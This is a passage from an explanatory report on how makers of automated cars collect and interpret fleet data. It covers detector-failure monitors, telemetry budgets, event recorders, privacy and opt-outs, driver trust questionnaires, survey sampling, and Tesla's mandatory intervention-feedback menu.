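The researchers then tested the monitor on new images, using only the 87% that fell within the remaining operating conditions. They compared it with four other monitors, including one that raised alarms at random. The table shows results for three of the five, as percentages of all images tested. A hazardous miss is a missed car in the path ahead.

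| Monitor | Misses flagged | Misses not flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any missed object** | | | |
| Salvi and colleagues' monitor | 1.8 | 39.7 | 1.4 |
| Neural network | 3.3 | 44.2 | 5.0 |
| Random alarms | 20.2 | 19.4 | 23.6 |
| **Hazardous misses only** | | | |
| Salvi and colleagues' monitor | 0 | 0.50 | 3.2 |
| Neural network | 0.48 | 0.09 | 76.9 |
| Random alarms | 0.15 | 0.23 | 43.1 |

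The new monitor flagged only about 4% of the images in which the detector had missed something, and none of the hazardous ones. It had the smallest safety gain of the five monitors in both comparisons, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that it increases safety more than its rivals. Salvi and colleagues say they had already excluded the bad conditions, which left little to gain. This explanation is hard to accept for missed objects in general, since the detector still missed something in about 41% of the remaining images.

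The monitor's advantage is that it raises few false alarms. The neural network flagged most of the hazardous misses, but it also flagged 77% of all images unnecessarily. There were only about 11 images with hazardous misses, so chance could explain much of the difference between monitors. The published figures are also inconsistent. Flagged and unflagged misses should add up to the detector's error rate, which is the same for every monitor, but the sums for missed objects range from 40% to 47%. The test used stored images, so it can't show how the monitor would perform in a moving car.

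### The data budget

False alarms matter because a car can send only a little of its data. At 40 Mbit/s, an hour of video takes up 18 GB. The hypothetical fleet drives 1 million km a day, which is 25,000 hours at an average of 40 km/h, so sending all the video would mean about 450 TB a day. Sending one 15-second clip per 100 km would mean 10,000 clips a day, or about 750 GB, which is 1/600 as much. A single owner's car would send 450 MB a month in clips, compared with 270 GB if it sent everything.

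Suppose engineers used the monitor of Salvi and colleagues to detect hazardous misses and trigger video uploads, and it wrongly flagged 3.2% of driving time, the same share as it did of images. The hypothetical fleet would send about 14 TB of useless video a day, 19 times its whole allowance. With the neural network as the trigger, it would send almost everything.

Reviewers' time is also limited. If the cars brake hard once every 500 km, the hypothetical fleet produces 2,000 clips of hard braking a day. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 67 hours, enough work for eight full-time reviewers, and only 20 of the clips would show a car braking without cause.

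### Random samples and exposure counters

Cars need to save some clips at random times as well as when a trigger fires, so that reviewers can compare the driving that set off the trigger with the rest. If reviewers find low sun in 30 of 100 clips of needless braking, they can't tell whether it matters without knowing how common it is in all driving. If 30% of the random clips show low sun too, there is no sign that it matters. If only 5% do, needless braking is about eight times as frequent in low sun as at other times (30 ÷ 5, divided by 70 ÷ 95). Software could instead record how often low sun occurs, but only if it can recognise low sun.

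Random clips can also reveal what a trigger misses, though engineers have to choose them carefully. In the hypothetical fleet, 1,000 clips a day taken completely at random would cover 167 km of driving, so reviewers would see a needless hard braking about once every 300 days. Engineers can find more needless braking by sampling just below the trigger's threshold. Suppose the fleet brakes at between 2 and 4 m/s² about 200,000 times a day and the cars save a random one in 1,000 of these brakings, which gives 6,000 clips in thirty days. If reviewers find no reason for the braking in 30 of them, the fleet braked moderately without need about 30,000 times that month, give or take a third. The hard-braking trigger would have caught 600 events in the same month, but none of these moderate brakings.

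This calculation works only if the server stores the sampling rate with each clip. Otherwise analysts can't tell whether a clip represents 1,000 braking events or just one.

Each car also keeps exposure counters, which let analysts turn counts into rates. These are running totals of distance and time with the system on, split by road type and software version, and of encounters with things such as school buses. At a kilobyte per car per day, the hypothetical fleet's totals come to 50 MB a day, less than a single clip. A car should send its totals even on days when no trigger fires, because otherwise analysts can't tell a car that drove without problems from one with a broken modem.

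### Crash recorders and automated-driving recorders

Telemetry goes to the manufacturer, which largely decides what to collect. Regulators also require recorders that stay in the car, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

The older type is the event data recorder, or crash recorder. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) explains that it typically stores data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags. A collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may therefore leave no recording.

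A data storage system for automated driving keeps a time-stamped log of when the automated system was in control, asked a person to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre, or detected a collision or serious fault. An event such as a collision also triggers a more detailed recording of how the vehicle moved and what its sensors registered. Chen and Hynd of TRL helped the UK government specify this data. Their team asked collision investigators which items were essential and which were useful, then worked through hypothetical incidents to show why each essential item was needed. Investigators can use the recorded data to compare what the system did with what its safety case claims.

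The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In April 2026, the group responsible for recorders had agreed that the draft should require camera images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Near misses are still under discussion. At its March meeting, the group wanted to clarify what counts as a near miss and how recording them would improve safety, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Until it does, manufacturers have to rely on telemetry for most of their leading measures.

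The group also chose a rate of 10 samples a second over 2 for crash recorders, although industry objected to the burden. At 108 km/h, a car travels 15 m between samples at the lower rate and 3 m at the higher one. In crashes involving driver assistance, investigators often want to know whether the driver was paying attention. Trade bodies for carmakers and their suppliers have proposed that crash recorders keep the driver-monitoring warnings from the 240 seconds before a collision, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

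National law decides who can access the data in a vehicle's recorder. According to *Autonomous Driving And Data Privacy* (Baeriswyl, 2026), Switzerland requires the automated-driving recorder to run whenever the automated system is driving, and gives access to its data mainly to the vehicle's registered keeper, the police, the courts and certain authorities.

| | Telemetry | Crash recorder | Automated-driving recorder |
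|---|---|---|---|
| **What starts it** | Any trigger the manufacturer installs, or a random timer | Usually a crash that sets off the airbags | Changes of control, emergency manoeuvres, faults and collisions |
| **Main use** | Finding and correcting faults across the fleet | Reconstructing one crash | Establishing who or what was driving, and how the system responded |
| **What it tends to miss** | Driving that sets off no trigger, and data the car never sends | Light impacts and near misses | Manual driving and many near misses |

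### Lost, late and wrong data

A car in an underground garage or a remote valley has to store its data until it can connect, and it must delete some if its memory fills up. Delays can also hide a fault. After the faulty update, the hypothetical fleet brakes needlessly 30 times a day. If a third of the clips wait several days for Wi-Fi, analysts will find only 20 of yesterday's events, which is the normal number for a full day. They can avoid this mistake by waiting, or by counting only cars whose clips and distance totals have both arrived. Some clips may never arrive. Owners who park on the street may have no Wi-Fi near the car, so a manufacturer that relies on Wi-Fi will get too little data from dense city driving.

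A violent crash can destroy the modem before the car sends any data. Protected memory helps, but the UN group had not resolved the issue of fire-resistant storage at its February 2026 meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Clock errors can reverse the recorded order of events. Suppose a driver brakes and the system's warning comes 0.3 seconds later. If the clock that times the warnings is half a second behind, the log will put the warning 0.2 seconds before the braking, and the system will appear to have alerted the driver. Cars can correct their clocks using satellite signals. They also need a counter that never jumps, so that engineers can put events in order when the car loses the signal in a tunnel.

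Different car models may record the same event differently. Suppose one model in the hypothetical fleet measures instantaneous deceleration and another averages it over half a second. If each brakes at 5 m/s² for 0.3 seconds, the first sets off the trigger, but the second registers only 3 m/s² and saves nothing. If the second model sells well, the fleet's hard-braking rate will fall without any improvement in the software. Analysts can guard against this by comparing each model only with its own earlier data.

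People may also tamper with the data. A car can sign each record cryptographically so that the server can check that the record came from that car and that nobody has altered it since. Numbering the records in sequence reveals deletions. But 5GAA's *A Framework for Dynamic Trustworthiness Assessment in Cooperative and Automated Vehicles* (2025), a white paper about messages that vehicles receive from outside, points out that a correctly signed message may still contain false information. The same is true of telemetry. If a driver hangs a weight on the steering wheel to imitate a hand, the car will sign and send records that wrongly show an attentive driver.

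### Consent and the people in the recordings

Video from a car shows strangers' faces and number plates, and the car's location history can reveal where the owner sleeps and which clinic they visit. Cabin cameras film the driver's eyes and may also film a passenger who doesn't know the camera is there.

Even technical data can be personal. Baeriswyl explains that under Swiss law, this can depend on whether somebody can link the data to a person, usually through the vehicle identification number. A company that links data on worn brake pads to the car's registered keeper might infer that the keeper drives aggressively. The inference might be wrong, since the keeper's son may do most of the driving. Removing the owner's name from telemetry is therefore weak protection if the identification number stays in.

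The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on EU privacy law, adopted guidelines for connected vehicles in 2021. It advises special care with location data, biometric data and data that could reveal traffic offences, and recommends processing data inside the car where possible. EU law also limits companies to using data for the purposes they have stated, so a manufacturer that collects cabin video to check whether drivers watch the road can't simply reuse it to help insurers set prices.

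In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission took action against General Motors over a similar change of purpose. It alleged that GM and its connected-car service OnStar had used a misleading enrolment process, collected precise location and driving behaviour data from millions of vehicles, and sold it to third parties without consent. GM settled, and the agency announced its final order in January 2026. For five years GM may not give such data to consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on people for lenders and insurers. For twenty years it must, with some exceptions, obtain express consent before collecting connected-vehicle data, and let people obtain and delete their data and opt out of the collection of location and driving behaviour data.

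Employees with access to recordings can misuse them. Reuters reported in 2023, based on interviews with former employees, that Tesla workers had shared private recordings from customers' cars over an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. Manufacturers can reduce this risk by logging who opens each clip and deleting clips when an investigation ends.

Owners can consent to the recording of their own driving, but not on behalf of the pedestrians the car records. Blurring faces gives pedestrians some protection, but it also hides where they were looking, which may be why the software predicted that they would wait.

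### Counting in the car

A car can protect privacy better by counting events itself and sending only the totals. In the hypothetical fleet, each car might report once a month how many times it braked hard on each type of road, while the video stays in the car.

Sending the manufacturer only totals makes an investigator's work much harder. If the totals rise after an update, nobody can tell whether the extra braking events happened on one bridge, because the totals don't include locations. Nobody can recount the events under a new definition either, such as one that lowers the threshold to 3.5 m/s². Without video, reviewers also can't identify events in which the car braked for an obstacle that it logged but that wasn't there.

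Some methods go further and have each car add a random number to its count, so that nobody can be sure of any one car's figure. In the hypothetical fleet, the faulty update adds about 300 needless brakings a month. If the random number typically changes each car's count by 1 in either direction, the errors mostly cancel out, but across 50,000 cars they still typically shift the monthly total by about 224. The difference between two months is then typically off by about 316, more than the 300 extra brakings. The manufacturer could instead add a much smaller random number once, to the fleet's total, but owners would then have to trust whoever adds up the individual counts.

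A compromise is to keep recent video in the car. If a car's totals look odd, the manufacturer asks the owner for particular clips and explains why. For the hypothetical fleet, thirty days of continuous video would need 270 GB of storage in every car. Some owners will refuse, and those who have just had a fright may be more willing to agree.

### Owners who opt out

Once owners can choose whether to share data, the cars that send it are no longer a random sample of the fleet. Suppose that 10,000 of the 50,000 owners in the hypothetical fleet opt out, and that these owners drive more on roads where the system struggles. Before the faulty update, their cars brake needlessly 4 times per 100,000 km, compared with 1.5 times for the rest. If all the cars drive the same distance, the true rate for the fleet is 2, but the manufacturer measures 1.5.

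The faulty update then raises every rate by 50%. The true rate rises to 3, above the safety case's threshold of 2.5, but the measured rate rises only to 2.25, so the manufacturer's figures wrongly show the system below the threshold.

Analysts would still see the 50% rise if they compared the months before and after the update, because the bias stayed the same. But the bias can change. If the fault is concentrated on one bridge and annoyed commuters there withdraw their consent, the measured rate will fall even though the bridge is just as dangerous. News of a privacy scandal could also raise or lower the rate within weeks, with no change to the software.

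Manufacturers can ask owners who refuse to share video whether they would still share distance totals and event counts, which reveal much less about them. They can also give extra weight to data from the cars that still share it in regions where many owners have opted out. This corrects for differences between regions, but not for differences between owners within a region. For example, an owner who drives home from a night shift may have opted out, while a neighbour who commutes in daylight has not.

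## Questionnaires and interviews with drivers and passengers

Suppose a driver in the hypothetical fleet of 50,000 cars uses the system every day for a month and then never again. The telemetry records the date of the last use but not why the driver stopped. The manufacturer has to ask the driver to find out whether, for example, the system frightened them at a roundabout or they found a job they can reach by train.

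The questionnaire must also cover what drivers believe the system does. A driver who wrongly thinks the system stops at red lights will produce ordinary telemetry until the first red light where no other car is already waiting. Questions with a right answer can expose such beliefs. If 15% of owners in the hypothetical fleet get the red-light question wrong, about 7,500 drivers need a clearer explanation or a better warning.

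Drivers can also describe surprising behaviour that doesn't set off a trigger, such as a car drifting towards lorries as it passes them. Passengers' accounts matter even more in a driverless taxi, because a frightened passenger has no wheel to grab and the data may not show that anything was wrong.

### Three trust scales

Psychologists usually measure an attitude with a scale, a set of statements, called items, that people rate. Averaging the ratings of several items reduces the influence of any one item's wording.

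In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) built what became the most widely used trust scale, which they published in a journal in 2000. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped to narrow a long list to 96 words, and 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Another 30 people rated the similarity of each pair among 30 of the words. The researchers grouped similar words and wrote 12 items from the groups. Some groups were odd, such as the one behind "The system is reliable", which included "friendship" and "love".

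Jian and colleagues said the scale still needed validation because participants had judged words rather than a machine they had used. They suggested making a system perform worse and checking whether people then rated it lower and relied on it less. Expert reviewers for *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database's online catalogue of questionnaires about robots and automation, add that it is unclear whether anyone tested the finished statements during development.

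Moritz Körber based his 2019 questionnaire on theory. He wrote 57 items on topics such as a system's competence, its predictability and its developers' intentions, then cut them to 19 after an online study. In a second online study, people rated an unreliable automated driving system lower than a reliable one. According to HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), the development met eight of 13 guidelines, not counting two items that Körber added after the analysis. The items about developers help a manufacturer separate opinions of the company from opinions of the car.

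The Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving, from 2020, measures trust in one situation the person has just experienced or watched. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) report in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* that the scale's developers found situational trust to be related to general trust in the system but distinct from it. For example, a driver may trust the system in general but think it handled a particular roundabout badly.

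| Scale | Sample content | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Jian** | "I can trust the system"; "The system is deceptive" | 12 items from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely), averaged after reversing the five distrust items, or averaged separately for trust and distrust |
| **Körber** | "The system reacts unpredictably"; "The developers take my well-being seriously" | 19 items from 1 to 5, averaged within six subscales after reversing the negative items |
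| **Situational** | Whether the car reacted appropriately; whether the situation was risky | Six items from 1 to 7, averaged after reversing the negative items |

Reversing an answer on a seven-point scale means subtracting it from 8, so that strong agreement with "The system is deceptive" lowers the trust score.

### How well the scales work

In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that the original Jian scale leans towards positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports that used the scale unaltered.

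Some people tend to agree with any statement, which may contribute to the bias. Someone who answers 6 to all 12 items scores 6 on the seven trust items and, after reversal, 2 on the five distrust items. The average is 4.3, a little above the midpoint of 4, so this tendency could explain only a small bias. Whatever its cause, the bias makes an average of 5.2 poor evidence that owners trust the system. A fall from 5.2 to 4.9 is more informative if the bias stays the same.

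Researchers also disagree about whether the scale measures one attitude or two. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposites because people rarely linked the same word to both (the correlation was about −0.95). But this is evidence about how people use words, and a driver can trust a car to keep its lane while being suspicious of it near cyclists.

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) tested the scale on 1,485 people, who watched videos of AI systems that worked well or badly. In the bad driving video, an automated car approached a crossing and seemed not to slow for a pedestrian. The 12 answers did not vary together as they should have if a single attitude lay behind them all. In the 2024 version of the study, the single-attitude model scored 0.157 on a standard index of misfit, where good models score below 0.06. Separating trust from distrust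 and dropping two items reduced this to 0.110, which is still too high, although two other indices were satisfactory.

One of the dropped items was "I am familiar with the AI", which would be especially misleading in a fleet survey. If a new owner's answer to it rises from 3 to 6 over the first few months, the average of the 12 items rises by 0.25, even if the owner trusts the car no more than before.

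McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, are more favourable and consider the scale a sound measure of trust overall. In their first study, 270 people read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed well or badly. Ratings of the car differed by 1.6 standard deviations between the good and bad versions, a very large gap. The scores also predicted whether people said they would use the system. The items again fell into two groups, but McGrath and colleagues point out that the negative wording of the distrust items could have caused this.

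The two readings are hard to decide between because all the distrust items are worded negatively. A manufacturer can avoid the issue by reporting separate averages for trust and distrust. A more serious limitation is that participants in both studies only watched or read about a car. It is easy to tell a competent car from one that seems about to hit a pedestrian, but it is uncertain whether the scale would detect the smaller changes that a typical update makes.

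McGrath and colleagues also produced a three-item short form that measures whether the person is confident in the system, finds it reliable and can trust it. They tested it on a virtual assistant in two studies, with 182 and 180 people, and it performed about as well as the full scale. However, all three items are positively worded, so a person who answers 6 to everything scores 6, compared with 4.3 on the full scale.

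Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify the questionnaires they use, but *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that altering parts of a validated scale can easily undo its validation. For instance, if a company replaces "the system" with a brand name, "I can trust Full Self-Driving" may well measure something different from "I can trust the system". If the manufacturer does change an item, it should do so before the first survey and keep the new wording afterwards.

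### What owners have told researchers

In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, published a survey of about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems, which drivers must supervise. In the survey, 53% of General Motors Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving.

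With about 200 users of each system, the margin of error is around 7 percentage points. Nissan's figure is clearly lower than the others, but the gap between the other two could be due to chance, though only barely. The survey can't establish why the figures differ. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads, which may encourage the belief. The three companies also attract different buyers.

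In 2023, Sina Nordhoff and colleagues published interviews with 103 Tesla drivers who were trying FSD Beta, an early version of FSD. Drivers described becoming complacent with the older Autopilot. Some let their minds wander, hung weights on the steering wheel to fool the check for hands, or fell asleep. FSD Beta made many of them more tense, because it might do the wrong thing at the worst moment. A questionnaire only about trust in "the car" would have combined these two experiences.

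The researchers recruited drivers largely through online communities, which attract enthusiasts, so the interviews can't show how many Tesla owners sleep at the wheel. But enthusiasts had little reason to invent stories that made them and their cars look bad. A manufacturer might hear fewer such admissions, since owners may fear that it will switch off their system or use their answers against them after a crash. To reduce that fear, it can hire an independent organisation that runs the survey and promises to pass on only anonymous results.

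The companies have since changed the software that both studies examined, so the results don't describe cars in 2026. Manufacturers can still ask today's drivers the same questions.

### Complacency as faults become rare

Complacency means that a driver supervises less closely than the system requires because it has worked well so far. The danger grows as faults become rarer, since the driver gets fewer reminders that supervision is necessary.

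Suppose a Level 2 system in the hypothetical fleet makes an error that the driver must correct once every 100 km. At 20 km a day, that is 73 errors a year per car, and an attentive driver who misses 0.5% of them misses one about every three years. Engineers then make the system 100 times better, so it makes one error every 10,000 km. If the driver becomes complacent and misses half of the remaining errors, they still miss one about every three years, so complacency has cancelled the whole improvement. If the driver had missed 5% of errors at the start, the better system would have cut missed errors by 90%, even with half of the remaining errors missed.

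Overreliance on the system can look like success in customer surveys, because trust scores rise and complaints fall. Questions about specific acts and beliefs are more likely to reveal it than "Do you pay attention?", since most people will say yes to that. A survey can ask whether the driver read a message during the last drive with the system on, and how many seconds of warning the driver expects before having to take over. A driver who expects ten seconds from a system that may give none is relying on it too much, even if they say they watch the road carefully.

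### Designing a survey for a fleet

Suppose the manufacturer is about to send an update to the hypothetical fleet. It selects 4,000 cars at random, including those whose drivers no longer use the system, and invites each car's most frequent driver, who may not be the registered owner, to take part. It then sends the update to a random half of these cars and withholds it from the other half for six weeks. If the update repairs a dangerous fault, withholding it that long would be wrong, and the manufacturer will have only the few days that a gradual release allows.

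Everyone answers the same questionnaire before the update and again four weeks after it:

1. What, if anything, did the system do on your last drive that surprised you?
2. The six situational trust items, about the same drive.
3. The 12 Jian items, about the system in general.
4. Four questions with right answers, for example whether the system stops at red lights.
5. Is there anywhere you have stopped using the system? If so, why?

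The open question comes first because the later items could suggest an answer. Someone who has just rated whether the system is "deceptive" may start looking for deception. Two people should sort the replies into categories independently and compare their results, because a reply like "it braked weirdly" could mean several things. Drivers who no longer use the system skip the questions about the last drive.

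The group without the update is needed because trust can change for other reasons. *The more you know* (2019) found in simulator experiments that trust rose during an automated drive. Suppose average trust falls from 5.2 to 5.0 among drivers who received the update, and rises from 5.2 to 5.3 among the others. The estimated effect of the update is −0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3. If 1,000 people in each group answer both times, and the changes in their scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the margin of error is about 0.1.

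Answers to the open question may explain why the trust score fell. Trust can also change when the driving hasn't. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019), a simulator study of 32 people, found higher trust when the car explained its actions before taking them. An update that adds spoken explanations might therefore raise the trust score even if it makes the braking worse.

### Memory and mood

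Drivers should receive the first two questions within a day of the drive, while they still remember the details. Over longer periods, people often remember striking events as more recent than they were, an error survey researchers call telescoping. The hypothetical fleet brakes unnecessarily 600 times a month. If every affected driver answered a survey about the past month, and half of those affected the month before wrongly included their event, the manufacturer would count 900 events, the same number it would expect after the faulty update.

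A survey taken right after a drive has its own distortions. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) asked 75 people to rate their trust in an automated aid after each of 40 rounds of a memory task. Outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) and a contrast effect (judging an experience by comparison with the ones around it) influenced how they adjusted their trust. A driver may similarly forgive reckless overtaking because it didn't cause an accident, or rate an average drive highly because the previous one was terrible.

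Some people's trust also changes faster than others'. Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues (2023), in *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving*, had 70 students ride in a simulator and rate their trust from 0 to 10 every 25 seconds. They classed 31 as believers, whose trust was fairly high and tended to rise, and 16 as disbelievers, whose trust stayed low or fell. The other 23 were "oscillators", whose trust swung with their latest experience. If real drivers are similar, a survey sent to everyone after the same foggy day may mostly measure how the fog affected their trust. The manufacturer can spread the invitations over several weeks, using the same schedule for both groups.

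### What 2,000 replies can show

Many companies would email the questionnaire to all 50,000 owners. Suppose 2,000 reply and 20% of them say they have stopped using the system. The usual formula for the margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer and n is the number of replies. Here the margin is 1.8 percentage points, and for 2,000 replies it is never more than 2.2 points, which it reaches when p is one half.

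This margin covers only the chance error in a random sample, but these 2,000 people chose to reply. The other 48,000 owners, 96% of the total, may differ from them. If 35% of those owners have stopped using the system, the figure for the whole fleet is 34%, not 20%. The replies alone are consistent with any figure from 1% to 96%. Doubling the number of replies would shrink the margin of error but might barely reduce the larger error that comes from who chose to reply.

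The manufacturer would do better to invite 2,500 owners at random and spend its money on reminders, phone calls and small payments. If 1,500 of them reply, the maximum margin of error is slightly larger, at 2.5 points, but only 40% of those invited don't reply. With the same rates of 20% among those who reply and 35% among those who don't, the true figure is 26%, so the survey is wrong by 6 points instead of 14. A response rate of 60% is ambitious for a car company, but even 30% would leave far fewer unknown answers than 4%.

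Manufacturers can also check whether owners who don't reply seem to differ from those who do. Where owners have agreed to share the data, telemetry shows how much of each car's distance is driven with the system on. If that share is 60% for people who replied and 35% for the rest, keen users are overrepresented in the replies. Analysts can give extra weight to replies from occasional users, but the occasional users who reply may be angrier than those who don't.

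Loyalty to a brand may affect both who replies and what they say. In *Predicting Trust In Autonomous Vehicles*, Kaufman, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,457 young adults and predicted their level of trust with 85.8% accuracy from personal factors alone. The best predictors included views of the technology's risks and benefits, previous experience, and trust in institutions such as carmakers and regulators. Part of a trust score therefore reflects the person more than the car, and a scandal at the company could suddenly lower it. Surveying the same people before and after an update removes the effect of stable differences between them. Comparing them with a group that didn't get the update helps separate the update's effect from that of a scandal, which should affect both groups alike.

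Even a perfect random sample, like satisfaction scores, is too coarse to detect an increase in rare faults. Of 2,000 drivers, about 24 would experience unneeded braking in a normal month and about 36 after the faulty update, a difference that chance could easily produce. The survey is better suited to common problems, such as misunderstanding red lights, which affects 15% of owners.

### Interviews and when to stop them

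An interviewer can ask what a driver meant by "it braked weirdly" and discover problems that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire. Going through one drive in order, from getting in to parking, helps because people asked for general opinions tend to give general answers. "What did you think the car was about to do?" is a better question than "Did you feel unsafe?", which suggests the answer.

Interviewers need variety more than a random sample. For the hypothetical fleet, they might choose ten people from each of several groups: heavy users, people who have stopped using the system, people who answered the factual questions wrongly, and people who drive a car someone else in their household bought. A driverless taxi company would include passengers who are blind or use a wheelchair, since they may have problems that others never notice, such as finding a car that has stopped across the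 road. Because the interviewers chose these people for their differences, the share who mention a problem is not a reliable estimate of how common it is across the fleet.

Researchers commonly stop interviewing when new interviews no longer produce new themes, a point they call saturation. Stopping after three interviews in a row with nothing new is a weak rule. If one driver in ten would mention a problem, there is a 73% chance that three drivers in a row will not. Twenty interviews would have an 88% chance of turning up that problem, but only a 33% chance of turning up a problem that one driver in fifty would mention.

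It is therefore safer to set a minimum number of interviews for each group and apply the stopping rule to each group separately. Otherwise, the interviews could end after three satisfied commuters in a row, before anyone has spoken to a driver who stopped using the system.

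## Reports about particular events: takeover prompts, voice notes and complaints

If a driver tells an interviewer only that "it sometimes brakes for nothing", engineers don't know which recordings to check. If the driver reports that the car braked for nothing on the ring road bridge at 8:14 on Tuesday, an engineer can open that car's recording of that minute, see whether the road was clear, and then check how other cars behaved on the same bridge.

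A driver may remember that the car "stopped dead" when the recording shows that it slowed from 110 to 80 km/h. But the recording rarely shows why the driver took over, and the driver's account can help explain that.

Reports are most useful when they are made immediately. If a car in the hypothetical fleet of 50,000 brakes needlessly but too gently to set off a trigger, it saves the video only if the driver takes over or presses a report button before the 30-second buffer overwrites it. Someone who emails the company three days later may describe the event well, but engineers will have little data to check the description against.

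Often only the manufacturer can compare a report with the car's recording. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash*, reports that a Tesla Model Y turning left killed a Batavia teacher. Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was engaged, and Tesla holds the video. A witness to such a crash can report what the car did, but needs Tesla or an official investigator to check the account against the video.

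### Tesla's intervention menu

At first, FSD testers could send Tesla a "snapshot" when the system did something wrong. Tesla watchers guessed that this was about ten seconds of video. In 2023, according to Teslarati, version 11.3 of FSD Beta also let drivers who had just intervened send Tesla "an anonymous voice message describing your experience".

Anonymity makes drivers more willing to talk, but it could also prevent the company from matching a message to its recording. A company can avoid this by storing both under the same random number, without the owner's name. However, it then can't phone the driver to clarify a vague message such as "it did the thing again".

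Until late April 2026, voice notes were optional, and the prompt disappeared after a few seconds if the driver ignored it. FSD v14.3.2 then introduced a menu that stayed on the screen until the driver chose a reason for the intervention or recorded a voice note, according to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’*. Tesla did not announce the change but added it to the release notes afterwards. It then revised the menu several times.

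| When | Choices | How to close the menu without choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Late April 2026 (v14.3.2) | Preference, Comfort, Critical, Other | Record a voice note, even an empty one |
| By 1 May | Navigation, Preference, Discomfort, Critical | The same |
| From 17 May (v14.3.3) | Navigation, Parking, Critical, Other | The same |
| By 20 June | The same four | Record for at least three seconds |
| From 21 November (v15, first customers) | No menu | |

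"Navigation" replaced "Other" because drivers had no good way to report a wrong route. The early menus also covered the navigation, climate and drive selection controls. The smaller design of 1 May left them uncovered. Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* quotes a tester who liked being able to answer "later when I'm ready".

Drivers soon learned to close the menu quickly by pressing the microphone button twice, which sent an empty voice note. Infobae's *Tesla te obliga a hablar* (2026), citing the website Not a Tesla App, reports that Tesla then required recordings of at least three seconds, which made choosing a label the faster option.

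Tesla's own description is much milder. Tesla invites drivers to help by "selecting an intervention reason on the main screen after taking over", but does not mention that drivers have no way to decline. Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6* (2026) reproduces this line from the release notes for v14.3.3, and Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6* shows it again in the notes for a later release.

Tesla removed the menu from v15, according to Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026), whose writer received the software early. The writer did not know whether Tesla removed it because of complaints or because it no longer needed the answers. Tesla began sending v15 to a first group of US customers on 21 November and planned a wide release for December, so cars still on v14 presumably keep the menu for now.

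The changing labels also make the answers hard to compare over time. Tesla added a "Parking" button in May, so a driver who took over to choose a parking space would probably have tapped "Preference" early that month and "Parking" later. A jump in "Parking" answers from zero would therefore not show that drivers were taking over to park more often.

### What compulsory labels gain and lose

Labels are useful because a computer can count them immediately. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) reports that Tesla had 1.7 million paid FSD customers in December 2026. If each sent one ten-second voice note a day, Tesla would receive about 4,700 hours of audio daily, and it would need 590 people working full time to listen to it all. Labels also help engineers begin sorting the recordings. Making labels compulsory prevents engineers from hearing only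 from enthusiasts.

Tesla appears to have used the answers. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that parking was the main reason drivers took over, and announced that FSD would learn their parking habits at places such as home and work. A count is enough to choose that kind of project, because parking trouble is common and rarely dangerous. But the label does not show whether the car parked badly or the driver just wanted a different space. Teslarati's *Tesla revises new Intervention Reporting system with Full Self-Driving* (2026) describes its writer taking over to back into a space for charging. The menu had no option for "nothing was wrong", so the writer usually chose "Preference", which Tesla could mistake for dissatisfaction.

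The most serious objection was that the menu distracted drivers. It appeared just after the driver had taken over, possibly in an emergency, and at 50 km/h a car travels 28 m during a two-second look at the screen. The smaller design weakened this objection because drivers could leave the menu open until they stopped, though they may still be tempted to tap it while moving. The evidence is limited to drivers' complaints, as neither Electrek nor Teslarati had measurements of where drivers looked or an example of a crash caused by the menu.

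The answers were also unreliable. Drivers told Electrek that they tapped an option at random when none fitted, and Teslarati reports that many annoyed owners chose "Critical" every time. Neither outlet could count these drivers, but some arithmetic shows how much they could distort the data.

Suppose drivers in the hypothetical fleet take over 1,000 times, and 50 of these takeovers are critical. In 300 cases the driver taps one of four labels at random, which puts about 75 taps on "Critical". Drivers label the other 700 takeovers correctly, including 35 critical ones. This gives 110 reports of critical takeovers, more than twice the true number. If annoyed drivers choose "Critical" in all 300 cases, the count rises to 335. Random taps can also make an improvement look smaller. If an update halves the number of critical takeovers to 25 per 1,000, the count with random taps falls by only 16%.

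This affects how to interpret Tesla's claim that v15 improved "the critical intervention rate by 25x". *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) points out that Tesla has not defined a critical intervention or said what the 25x is measured against. If the old rate included "Critical" labels from annoyed drivers, removing the menu would have improved it without any change in the driving. Tesla may instead have classified the interventions from recordings, in which case removing the menu would not have affected the rate, but outsiders can't tell which method it used.

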